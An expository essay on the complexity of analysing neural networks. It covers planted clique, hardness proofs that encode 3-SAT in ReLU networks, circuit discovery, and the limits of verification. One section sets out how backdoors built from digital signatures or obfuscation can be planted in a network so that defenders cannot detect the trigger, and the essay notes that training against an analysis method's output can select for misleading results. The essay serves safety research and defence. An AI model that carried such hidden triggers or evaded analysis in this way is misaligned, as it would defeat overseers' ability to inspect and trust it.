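# Are trained neural networks closer to random, worst-case or planted instances?

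## The three kinds of instance, and what it means to analyse a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and the resulting network often does its task well without anyone knowing how. Analysing a network means working out facts about its behaviour, such as how it responds on average, whether some input makes it misbehave, and which part of it does what. Any guarantee for a method of analysis applies only to some class of networks. The class may be every possible network (the worst-case regime), networks whose weights are independent random numbers (the random regime), or networks that are random except for a structure that someone has deliberately placed in them (the planted regime). Trained networks fit none of these descriptions exactly, but it matters which one they come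 closest to, because what an analyst can compute differs enormously between them.

In the simplest design, a network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with two hidden layers computes

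f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where x is the input and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices. Without the ReLU the three matrices would multiply out into one, and anyone could read off the network's behaviour. With it, each hidden entry (a neuron) is active for some inputs and silent for others, and the number of possible patterns of activity grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Before training, the computer fills the matrices with independent random numbers, usually Gaussian ones. This step is called initialisation, and it puts the network in the random regime by construction. Gradient descent then measures the network's error on examples from a dataset, calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. It is much less clear which regime the network belongs to after training.

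### One problem in three regimes

A computational problem is a general question, and an instance is one particular input to it. In the problem of finding a large clique, the instance is a graph, which consists of nodes and edges that join some pairs of them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other, in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proposed answer is easy to check, since 300 people make only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

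In the worst-case regime an algorithm must succeed on every graph, including any that an adversary has built to defeat it. Clique is NP-hard here, so a method that solved it on every graph in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size) would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still open in December 2026. Even finding a rough answer is hard. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, cite the standard theorem that, if P ≠ NP holds even when randomised algorithms are allowed, every polynomial-time algorithm meets some graph of n nodes that contains a clique of n^0.99 nodes, but in which the algorithm usually fails to find a clique of even n^0.01 nodes.

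In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The hypothesis had implied some sharper claims about clique, including that it takes time exponential in the number of nodes. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that such claims may still be true, though the hypothesis no longer supports them. The NP-hardness of clique never depended on the hypothesis.

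In the random regime the graph comes from a simple distribution, and the algorithm needs to succeed only on most draws. If each pair of nodes is joined independently with probability 1/2, a given set of k nodes is a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying by the number of such sets gives the expected number of cliques of size k. The largest clique has roughly the size at which that number drops below one, which is about 2 log₂ n nodes to leading order. For n = 10,000 the leading term is about 27, but smaller corrections still matter at this size. The exact formula gives about 12 expected cliques of 21 nodes and 0.003 of 22, so the largest clique almost always has 21 nodes.

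We can predict the size of the largest clique from the randomness alone, without looking at the graph, but this does not find the clique. A simple way to look for one is greedy search, which picks a node, discards every node not joined to it, and repeats with those that remain. Each pick halves the remaining candidates, so with 10,000 nodes the search ends after about log₂ n, or 13, picks, which is half the maximum clique size to leading order. Richard Karp asked long ago whether any polynomial-time algorithm can beat greedy search by a constant factor, and the question remains open. Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs*, made the first progress on the running time. For a clique ten per cent larger than greedy's, their algorithm cuts the exponent of n from about ½ log₂ n to about 0.005 log₂ n. The exponent still grows with n, so the algorithm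 does not run in polynomial time.

In the planted regime, someone takes the same random graph, picks k nodes at random and adds every missing edge among them. The task is to find those nodes, or at least to detect that edges were added. The purely random graph is the null model, the structureless distribution that the analyst compares the instance with.

How easy this is depends on k. With n = 10,000 a typical node has 5,000 neighbours, give or take 50. Membership of a planted clique of 100 nodes adds about 50 more, which is one standard deviation, and thousands of ordinary nodes exceed the average by that much through luck. Picking out the nodes with the most neighbours therefore works only for cliques of order √(n log n), about 300 here. Methods that pool the evidence from all the edges at once do better. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and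 recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review them: the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix of edges reveals a clique from about √n nodes, or 100, and a message-passing algorithm from 2015 recovers one from about 0.61√n. Their own algorithm gets down to about 0.33√n in roughly the time of a matrix multiplication. (These constants are exact only as n grows without limit.)

A simple trick lowers the constant further. The algorithm guesses a few nodes and keeps only the nodes joined to all of them. If the guessed nodes are in the clique, each one halves the number of nodes outside the clique and keeps almost all of those inside, so the clique stands out more. Guessing more nodes means trying more combinations. If k is any fixed fraction of √n, a fixed number of guessed nodes is enough and the running time stays polynomial, but for k = n^0.49 the number of guessed nodes has to grow with log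 n and the running time is no longer polynomial. The barrier is therefore at order √n, whatever the constant.

### Where the planted clique conjecture stands

The planted clique conjecture is the claim that this barrier is real: for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique when k is below n^(1/2−ε), even though exhaustive search would. With 10,000 nodes, the disputed range of k is narrow, from the low twenties to somewhat under 100. With a billion nodes, it runs from about 60 to about 30,000.

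Nobody had refuted the conjecture by the start of December 2026. Le and colleagues reported in November that they knew of no polynomial-time algorithm below √n. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, builds a public-key encryption scheme whose security rests on the conjecture and a second assumption, about noisy equations. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical results OpenAI had released by October 7, lists no title on planted clique among its 40 families in theoretical computer science.

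It is harder to judge how far to trust the planted clique conjecture than it was a year ago. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, lists several central hardness hypotheses that AI systems helped to refute within weeks, and refutes one more, about cliques in hypergraphs, where edges join three or more nodes. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published a note he had written two years earlier on why people believed three of these hypotheses, all of which turned out to be false. The first reason he gave was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. The same reason is behind the planted clique conjecture.

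It also has support from theorems. Kunisky and Mao cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot get below √n, or cannot get far below it. But the hyperclique hypothesis had similar support. Earlier researchers had proved that, in its simplest case, every algorithm of a certain algebraic type takes about n⁴ steps, no better than exhaustive search. Fischer's algorithm splits the calculation into pieces and evaluates different pieces in different orders, which the theorem did not cover. A lower bound for a restricted family is therefore evidence about all algorithms only to the extent that the best algorithm is likely to belong to that family.

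On the other hand, several of the refuted hypotheses claimed an exact exponent and were only slightly off. The new algorithm for 3SUM (do any three numbers in a list add up to zero?) takes n^1.9992 steps, where the conjecture required n². Refuting the planted clique conjecture would take a much bigger improvement, from today's exponent, which grows with log n, to the constant exponent of a polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture remains the best available account of the planted regime, though its wording needs care. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that one published version was false because a planted clique adds edges, so counting edges distinguishes graphs with a planted clique from graphs without one slightly more often than that version allowed.

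### What "closer to" can mean for one fixed network

A trained network is a single array of numbers, whereas "random" describes a way of producing instances and "worst case" describes a demand on algorithms. Neither is a property that a single instance can have by itself. Under the coin-tossing model, every graph on 10,000 nodes has the same probability, 2^(−49,995,000), including the graph in which every pair shares an edge. An instance's probability therefore doesn't indicate whether it looks random.

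One measure of a single object's randomness is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A typical random graph has no description much shorter than its full list of edges. Planting a clique shortens the description a little, because we can list the clique's members instead of the edges among them. Hirahara and Shimizu prove that the planted clique conjecture is equivalent to the worst-case statement that every fast algorithm fails at least half the time on some graph that contains a clique but otherwise has almost no compressible structure. In that setting, the planted regime is the worst case restricted to graphs without short descriptions.

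This standard is elegant but nearly useless as a test for networks. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A computer also generates "random" weights from a short seed and a short program, so by this standard even an untrained network is highly structured, though no practical method of analysis would detect the structure.

For a given question, a network is close to a regime when methods justified for that regime give correct answers about the network. Suppose a formula derived for independent Gaussian weights predicts a trained network's average output to within one per cent. The network is then close to random for questions about average output. It can still be far from random for another question, if the same formula fails badly there.

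*On Super Strong ETH*, by Vyas and Williams, shows that one algorithm can be faster on random and planted instances than on worst-case ones. The algorithm, PPZ, is an old method for satisfying logical formulas whose clauses each contain k variables. It goes through the variables in order, sets any variable that a clause forces, and tosses a coin for the rest. On random and planted formulas with n variables, repeated runs find a solution in about 2^(n(1 − c log k/k)) steps for some constant c. On the worst formulas PPZ needs about 2^(n(1 − c′/k)) steps, which is far slower for large k. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted the hypothesis in the paper's title, but the comparison between regimes still holds because it is a theorem about one algorithm. Running PPZ on a single formula of unknown origin could therefore give some evidence about which kind it resembles.

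Success is stronger evidence than failure, though. If a method for random or planted instances succeeds on a network, that settles the matter for the question at hand. If every known method fails, the network may be a hard instance, or it may have a structure nobody has thought to look for. Worst-case theorems cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they show only that some hard instance exists. As Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity, P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about.

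### Training and analysis are separate problems

People often confuse two computational problems that involve neural networks. In training, the instance is a dataset and the network's design, and the answer is a set of weights with low error. In analysis, the instance is the weights, and the answer is a fact about the function they compute. Each problem has its own worst-case hardness theorems, and a result about one doesn't directly imply anything about the other.

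Training is hard in the worst case, but gradient descent succeeds on real data. This is evidence that real datasets are benign instances of the training problem, but it leaves open whether the resulting weights are benign instances of the analysis problem. Gradient descent selects weights for low error, and no part of it selects for weights that are easy to analyse. Confusing the two problems can therefore lead to the mistaken inference that, because training succeeds in practice, the hardness of analysis will be equally harmless.

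Planting a clique in a random graph is easy, but finding it afterwards takes more than polynomial time if the planted clique conjecture holds. The person who planted it can write down where it is, and anyone can then check it quickly. It therefore matters whether someone analysing a network has only the weights or also a record of training, such as the data and the weights at earlier steps. The parallel is imperfect, because gradient descent works without a description of the structure it builds and doesn't produce one. A training record gives only indirect evidence of that structure, and how much an analyst can learn from it is a separate question.

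### The questions, and what sampling can answer

Write f for the function that the network computes, and suppose that its inputs x come from some known distribution. Most of what people want from an analysis comes down to one of these:

- Average output: what is the mean of f(x)?
- Probability of a rare output: how often does f(x) land in some unusual set, for example one harmful action in a billion runs?
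- Existence of a bad input: is there any permitted x at all for which f(x) lands in that set?
- Location of structure: which weights, neurons or directions in the network produce a given behaviour?

Questions about the same instance can differ in difficulty, as the clique example shows. Checking 10,000 random pairs of nodes is enough to estimate what fraction of all pairs share an edge. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point for any graph, even one chosen by an adversary. Deciding whether the graph contains a clique of 300 nodes is NP-hard in the worst case, and finding the nodes that form it is at least as hard.

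A random graph on 10,000 nodes is extremely unlikely to contain a clique of 60, so the answer "there is none" is almost always right. Proving that a particular graph has none is harder. Hirahara and Shimizu call this task refutation. The algorithm must never certify a graph that contains a large clique as free of one, except with a small probability of error from its own random choices, and it must still certify most random graphs. A fast refutation algorithm for cliques well below √n would disprove the planted clique conjecture. Similarly, certifying that a particular network has no bad input requires more than expecting that a typical network of its kind has none.

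The default way to estimate the network's average output is to run it on randomly drawn inputs and take the mean. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the typical error after N runs is at most 1/(2√N), so an additive error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, up to a constant. By the standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 runs are enough to be 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.01.

Sampling takes about 1/p runs on average to find a rare output, where p is the output's probability. The chance of missing it in all N runs is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This is about 37 per cent when N = 1/p, and falls to 5 per cent at about 3/p runs. An analyst therefore needs billions of runs to expect to see an output that occurs once in a billion. If the output never appears, that only puts an upper limit on p, however many runs there were. It doesn't show that p is zero, so sampling can't prove that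 no bad input exists. Sampling also treats the network as a closed box, so it gives no direct information about where any structure lies.

Sampling's error bounds hold in every regime. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the network's size or on how its weights came about, although each run of a larger network takes more computation. The analyst only needs to be able to draw inputs from the right distribution. Sampling is therefore the natural baseline for mechanistic estimates, which an analyst deduces from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Such an estimate has to be more accurate than sampling for the same computing time, or answer a question that sampling cannot.

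## Worst case: networks whose behaviour is provably hard to determine

A worst-case guarantee has to cover even weights chosen to defeat the method, and such weights are easy to construct. A ReLU neuron can check a small logical condition, and a few hundred of them can encode a logic problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Answering simple questions about the resulting network is then as hard as solving the logic problem.

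### Encoding 3-SAT in ReLU neurons

An instance of 3-SAT is a formula over n true-or-false variables. It consists of m clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution assigns values to the variables that make every clause true. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes 3-SAT as the prototypical NP-complete problem, from which theorists derive the others.

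Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that an assignment is a list of n zeros and ones that can serve as a network's input. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has value 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so it outputs 0 and the clause has value 1. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 0 only when x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₃ = 0.

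One more neuron joins the clauses. If their values are c₁ to c_m, the network's output is

ReLU(c₁ + … + c_m − (m − 1)).

When every clause holds, the sum is m and the output is 1. When k ≥ 1 clauses fail, the ReLU receives 1 − k, which is zero or less, and the output is 0. The neurons need constant biases, which an extra input fixed at 1 can supply. The network outputs 1 on the solutions of the formula and 0 on every other assignment. A polynomial-time method that could tell, for any weights, whether some input produces a 1 would solve 3-SAT, so deciding this is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues published a hardness proof for ReLU networks in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange revisited the problem in 2021.

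Many networks accept fractional inputs, and the construction fails on such inputs. If every variable is ½, the literals of each clause add up to 1½, and the network outputs 1 whatever the formula is. We can fix this by subtracting, inside the output neuron, each variable's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, this distance is x − ReLU(2x − 1). Solutions still give 1 because all their distances are zero.

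If the formula has no solution, the repaired network outputs exactly 0 on every fractional input as well. Rounding the input to the nearest zeros and ones gives an assignment that violates some clause, which we can assume contains three different variables. Before rounding, the literals of that clause had values d₁, d₂ and d₃, equal to the distances of their variables. The clause therefore lowers the sum inside the output neuron by at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃, and the distances lower it by at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃ more. Together they lower it by at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The network's maximum output is thus 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, and estimating that maximum even to within 0.4 is NP-hard. The network has a single hidden layer of m + 2n neurons.

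### Averages and circuits in the same network

On zero-one inputs, the average output of the encoded network is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Computing this average exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. But running the network on about 18,000 random inputs will usually estimate it to within 0.01, as it would for any network with outputs between 0 and 1.

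Suppose the formula has 100 variables and exactly one solution. The true average is then 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Sampling will almost certainly return 0, which is very close to the true average but doesn't show whether a solution exists. Estimating the average to within a factor of two is still hard, because it requires distinguishing 0 from 10^(−30).

Locating structure in the encoded network is also hard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks from their internals, often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour when all the others are switched off. Anyone who could find the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on every input, with switched-off neurons fixed at 0, could solve 3-SAT. If the formula has no solution, the network always outputs 0 and the empty circuit is enough, whereas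 if it has one, the circuit must contain at least the output neuron. Checking a proposed circuit is no easier, since confirming that the empty one is faithful means proving that the formula has no solution. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies problems of this kind.

An analyst can avoid this difficulty by requiring the circuit to match the network only on most inputs. They can check this quickly for any proposed circuit by sampling inputs. But a circuit that passes may leave out the neurons that matter on rare inputs.

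### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Until October 2026, theorists could make a sharper claim by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It implies that, for some constant c > 0, every method of deciding whether the encoded networks ever output 1 needs 2^(cn) steps on some of them. That lower bound is false, because OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula, and the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both this algorithm and the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also count solutions, so computing the exact average of an encoded network doesn't take exponential time either.

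NP-hardness and #P-hardness still hold, because they depend on the encoding and not on any assumption about running times. The new algorithms also help very little with networks that are much larger than their inputs. Applying a 3-SAT algorithm to an arbitrary network requires translating the network into a formula, and the standard translation adds at least one variable per neuron. For a network with 1,000 zero-one inputs and a million neurons, the formula has over a million variables. Slightly reducing an exponent of a million doesn't help when trying every input takes only 2^1000 runs. Fortnow makes the same point in Computational Complexity about other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, whose translations into 3-SAT need too many variables for the algorithm to help.

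The refutation has no practical effect yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers.

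### Obfuscated networks and backdoors

An NP-hardness proof shows that hard instances exist (if P ≠ NP) but doesn't show how to produce one, and many 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. Cryptography provides ways to produce hard instances. ReLU neurons can imitate the gates of a digital circuit: "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), and "not a" is 1 − a. Any program that can run as a circuit can therefore run as a network of about the same size, so any technique for hiding what a program does can also hide what a network does.

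A digital signature scheme can make a network's behaviour hard to determine. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check a signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in reasonable time. Suppose an attacker adds neurons that check whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if it is, reverse the network's answer. An analyst might recognise the signature check in the weights and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, credit Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) with a backdoor of this type. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe another kind of backdoor, where even a defender who has the complete model cannot distinguish it from a clean one.

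Because of these results, Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier job. The defender sees one particular input and has to judge whether it is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
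4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if the defender can win with probability close to 1 against every attacker. The trigger x* must be drawn at random because an attacker who could choose it, or see it before choosing f, could start with a function that already had an odd value at x* and "insert the backdoor" by changing that value to a normal one. The clean and backdoored cases would then look alike.

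A defender with unlimited computing time wins with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns the function from labelled examples, predicts its value on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the model's output differs. With m examples, the prediction is wrong at most about d/m of the time. But the labels come from a model that may be backdoored, and the chance that at least one is corrupted can be as high as mε. The defender therefore needs m to be well above d and well below 1/ε. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, 30,000 examples keep both sources of error near 3 per cent, and a majority vote over repeated attempts reduces the error further.

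Limits on computing time change the result. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. "Learnable" here means PAC learnable, a strong requirement under which a polynomial-time algorithm must be able to approximate every function in the class from random examples drawn from any distribution. The converse is false, since some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

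For circuits of polynomial size, and so for neural networks in general, they prove that efficient defence is impossible if two cryptographic tools exist. The first, an indistinguishability obfuscator, is a program that rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The second, a puncturable pseudorandom function, uses a secret key to produce bits that look random. The key's owner can also make a "punctured" key that gives the right bit everywhere except at one chosen input, where the bit still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

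The attack combines them roughly as follows. The original f is an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function. For f*, the attacker punctures the key at the trigger, writes in the opposite bit there, and obfuscates the result. Obfuscation hides whether a circuit contains a punctured key. The bit at the trigger looks random either way, so the defender cannot tell whether it is the right one. On a uniformly random n-bit input, f and f* differ with probability 2^(−n). This is far below the threshold below which a defender with unlimited time would succeed, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

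Small decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 1.5 per cent of inputs end up deeper than 15 steps. Suppose that ε is one in a trillion, or about 2^(−40). The trigger lies in some leaf of f and some leaf of f*, and the two functions differ on every input that the two leaves share. If the leaves have depths j and k, that overlap is at least 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs, so j + k must be at least about 40. The leaf in f is almost always at depth 15 or less, which puts the one in f* at depth 25 or more. A defender can therefore flag any input that ends up deeper than 15 steps. This only requires running the tree once and looking at the input's path, so the defender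 doesn't have to learn the function that the tree computes. Nobody knows how to learn such trees in polynomial time.

### How secure the cryptographic assumptions are

Several results in late 2026 weakened assumptions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of lattice cryptography relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from linear equations with small random errors. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are versions of LWE whose equations have extra algebraic structure, which makes keys shorter.

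In November, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) steps. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured ones. The group considered the lack of improvement meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

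Gains on ordinary computers have been smaller. The algorithm in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves unstructured LWE in 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps for some parameter ranges. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also leads to slightly subexponential attacks on structured LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives one such attack and finds that it would start to help only at astronomical sizes. All these attacks take much more than polynomial time.

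None of this directly removes the assumptions behind the backdoor theorem. Puncturable pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, so they don't depend on lattice assumptions. Indistinguishability obfuscation has less certain foundations. The best-founded constructions, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, combine several assumptions, including one about elliptic curves. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, but they did not name the affected schemes. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the building blocks of obfuscation are among them. If they were, the proof that general networks cannot be defended would lose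 its support, but the NP-hardness results would still hold.

### Do trained networks resemble these constructions?

The encoded network has weights that are exactly 0, 1, −1 or 2, and each clause neuron reads just three inputs. No trained network looks like that, which is reasonable evidence that ordinary training doesn't encode 3-SAT formulas in the weights. But appearance is a weak test, because obfuscation is designed to remove recognisable patterns and because the encoding can be small. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs only 630 hidden neurons, which could sit among millions of ordinary ones without noticeably changing any overall statistic of the weights.

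A better argument is that gradient descent never finds many of the functions that networks can express. The standard example is parity, which is whether an even or odd number of the inputs in some hidden subset equal 1. A small network can compute any parity function, but any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so gradients are nearly useless for finding the right one. Each gradient is an average over inputs, and for any quantity between −1 and 1 that gradient descent might average, at most a million parities have a correlation with it of 0.001 or more. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 possible target parities, so the gradient is almost the same for nearly all of them.

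There is a stronger reason why gradient descent cannot learn pseudorandom functions: any algorithm that learned them from examples would break their pseudorandomness. Gradient descent therefore could not produce the networks in the backdoor theorem from examples of their behaviour, but an attacker could still create them by editing the weights directly.

Training and analysis are separate problems. Parity is nearly impossible to learn by gradient descent but trivial to analyse in a neatly wired network, where its average over random inputs is exactly ½. Networks with random weights are also hard to learn from examples under some assumptions, though their average behaviour is often predictable. The theorem that learnable classes are defendable requires an algorithm that learns every function in the class, so we can't use it to infer that a network is easy to analyse just because gradient descent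 succeeded on one dataset.

We also can't judge from the loss landscape whether a training problem is hard in the worst case. The loss landscape is the network's error viewed as a surface over all possible weights, and a common explanation of why training works is that this surface is benign, meaning it has no poor local minima to get stuck in. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on tree tensor networks, which are simplified models arranged as a tree, where each node combines its inputs by multiplication and addition. These networks can represent any logical formula that uses each variable once, including parity, so they can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time.

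Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved, with computer-checked versions of the two main theorems, that the landscape is benign in a specific sense. For every target that the model can represent, any local minimum that also has the smallest possible weights for the function it computes is a global minimum. From any other point, a path leads to lower error without going uphill. The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the surface is level but not at a minimum. For parity with n inputs, one saddle is so flat that moving a small distance r away lowers the error by at most about r^(n/2). With n = 100 and r = 0.1, that is 10^(−50), far too small to guide gradient descent. Worst-case targets can therefore have landscapes without bad minima, so this property cannot be what separates real tasks from the hard ones.

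The most direct evidence about analysis comes from verification tools, which try to prove that no input in a given region makes a network misbehave. Once we know which neurons are active, a ReLU network is a linear function and easy to check. A verifier therefore splits the problem into cases by neuron state. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 cases, but within a small region of inputs most neurons never change state. If only 20 can change, about a million cases remain, and good bounds eliminate many of those without further splitting. Katz and colleagues, who published the 2017 hardness proof, also built a verifier and used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020.

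These successes show that some trained networks are far from worst-case for some questions. How far this extends to large networks is doubtful. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses the problem using a project in which Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. Checking every input gave the tightest bound and the longest proof. Proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter, but the bounds loosened as the proofs shrank.

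ARC argues that a proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, even by accident. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 terms, each uncertain by about 0.01. If the errors have independent random signs, their sum is typically about 1. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for a sum of 100, and later layers can amplify the excess. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are not a workable long-term goal for large networks. However, the bound is loose because a proof requires certainty, so it doesn't show that the network is a hard instance. An estimate that treated the errors as independent might be accurate.

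### Training as a selection pressure

If we give up certainty, we accept a method that fails on some rare settings of the weights. The objection is that optimisation selects rare settings. Suppose a method fails on a fraction δ of randomly drawn networks, and we keep only the fraction p that fit some training data. The method could then fail on as much as a fraction δ/p of the networks we keep. A random network matches 1,000 coin-flip labels with probability 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Even a method that fails on only one random network in 10^100 could therefore fail on every network that matches the labels.

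The actual failure rate could be lower than this upper limit. If fitting the data has nothing to do with whether the method works, selection leaves the failure rate at δ. Gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random until one fits, so the formula describes it only loosely. But there is good reason to expect some connection between fitting the data and the method failing, because a network that performs a task well needs coordinated weights, and a method that assumes independent errors fails when weights are coordinated. The connection becomes stronger if developers use the method's output as part of the training signal, because training then favours weights that produce a good output, whether or not that output is correct.

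ARC expects that an explanation of a network will have to develop alongside its training, to account for how optimisation shaped the weights, including any backdoors. An analyst who starts from the finished weights may have to search for structure that was easier to follow as it formed. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether suitable advice always exists.

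## Random: networks with independently drawn weights

At initialisation, every value inside a network is a sum of many small terms with random signs. Such sums behave very regularly when there are enough terms, so an analyst can predict a good deal about a wide random network (one with many neurons per layer) without running it.

### How signals pass through random layers

Take one fixed input, and suppose that each layer has n neurons and each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance c/n. A neuron multiplies the outputs h₁, …, h_n of the previous layer by its weights and adds them up. The total, before the ReLU acts on it, is the neuron's pre-activation. Because the weights are independent, its variance is

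q = (c/n)(h₁² + … + h_n²).

The neurons of this layer have independent Gaussian pre-activations with variance q. The ReLU sets the negative ones, about half of them, to zero, so the average square falls from q to q/2. Putting this into the same formula for the next layer gives

q_next = (c/n) × n × q/2 = cq/2.

With c = 2, the variance stays constant from layer to layer. With c = 1, it shrinks by a factor of about a million over 20 layers, and with c = 3, it grows more than 3,000-fold. The standard choice for ReLU networks is therefore a weight variance of 2/n, known as He initialisation.

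The recursion is exact only on average. In any particular network with c = 2, each layer multiplies q by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. This factor typically differs from 1 by 14 per cent at width 256 and by 2 per cent at width 10,000. Over L layers the relative variance adds up to roughly 5L/n, so a network counts as wide only if n is much larger than L.

A similar recursion describes how differently the network responds to two inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, follow the correlation k between a neuron's pre-activations on the two inputs, over the random choice of weights. For ReLU, the correlation one layer later is

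C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k))/π.

In a random ReLU network, two unrelated inputs start with a correlation of about 0. The correlation rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, then to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after two, three and four. It keeps rising towards 1, so a very deep network gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length.

As the width grows without limit, the network's outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so these variances and correlations fully describe their distribution. In this limit, the network is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, and Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2018.

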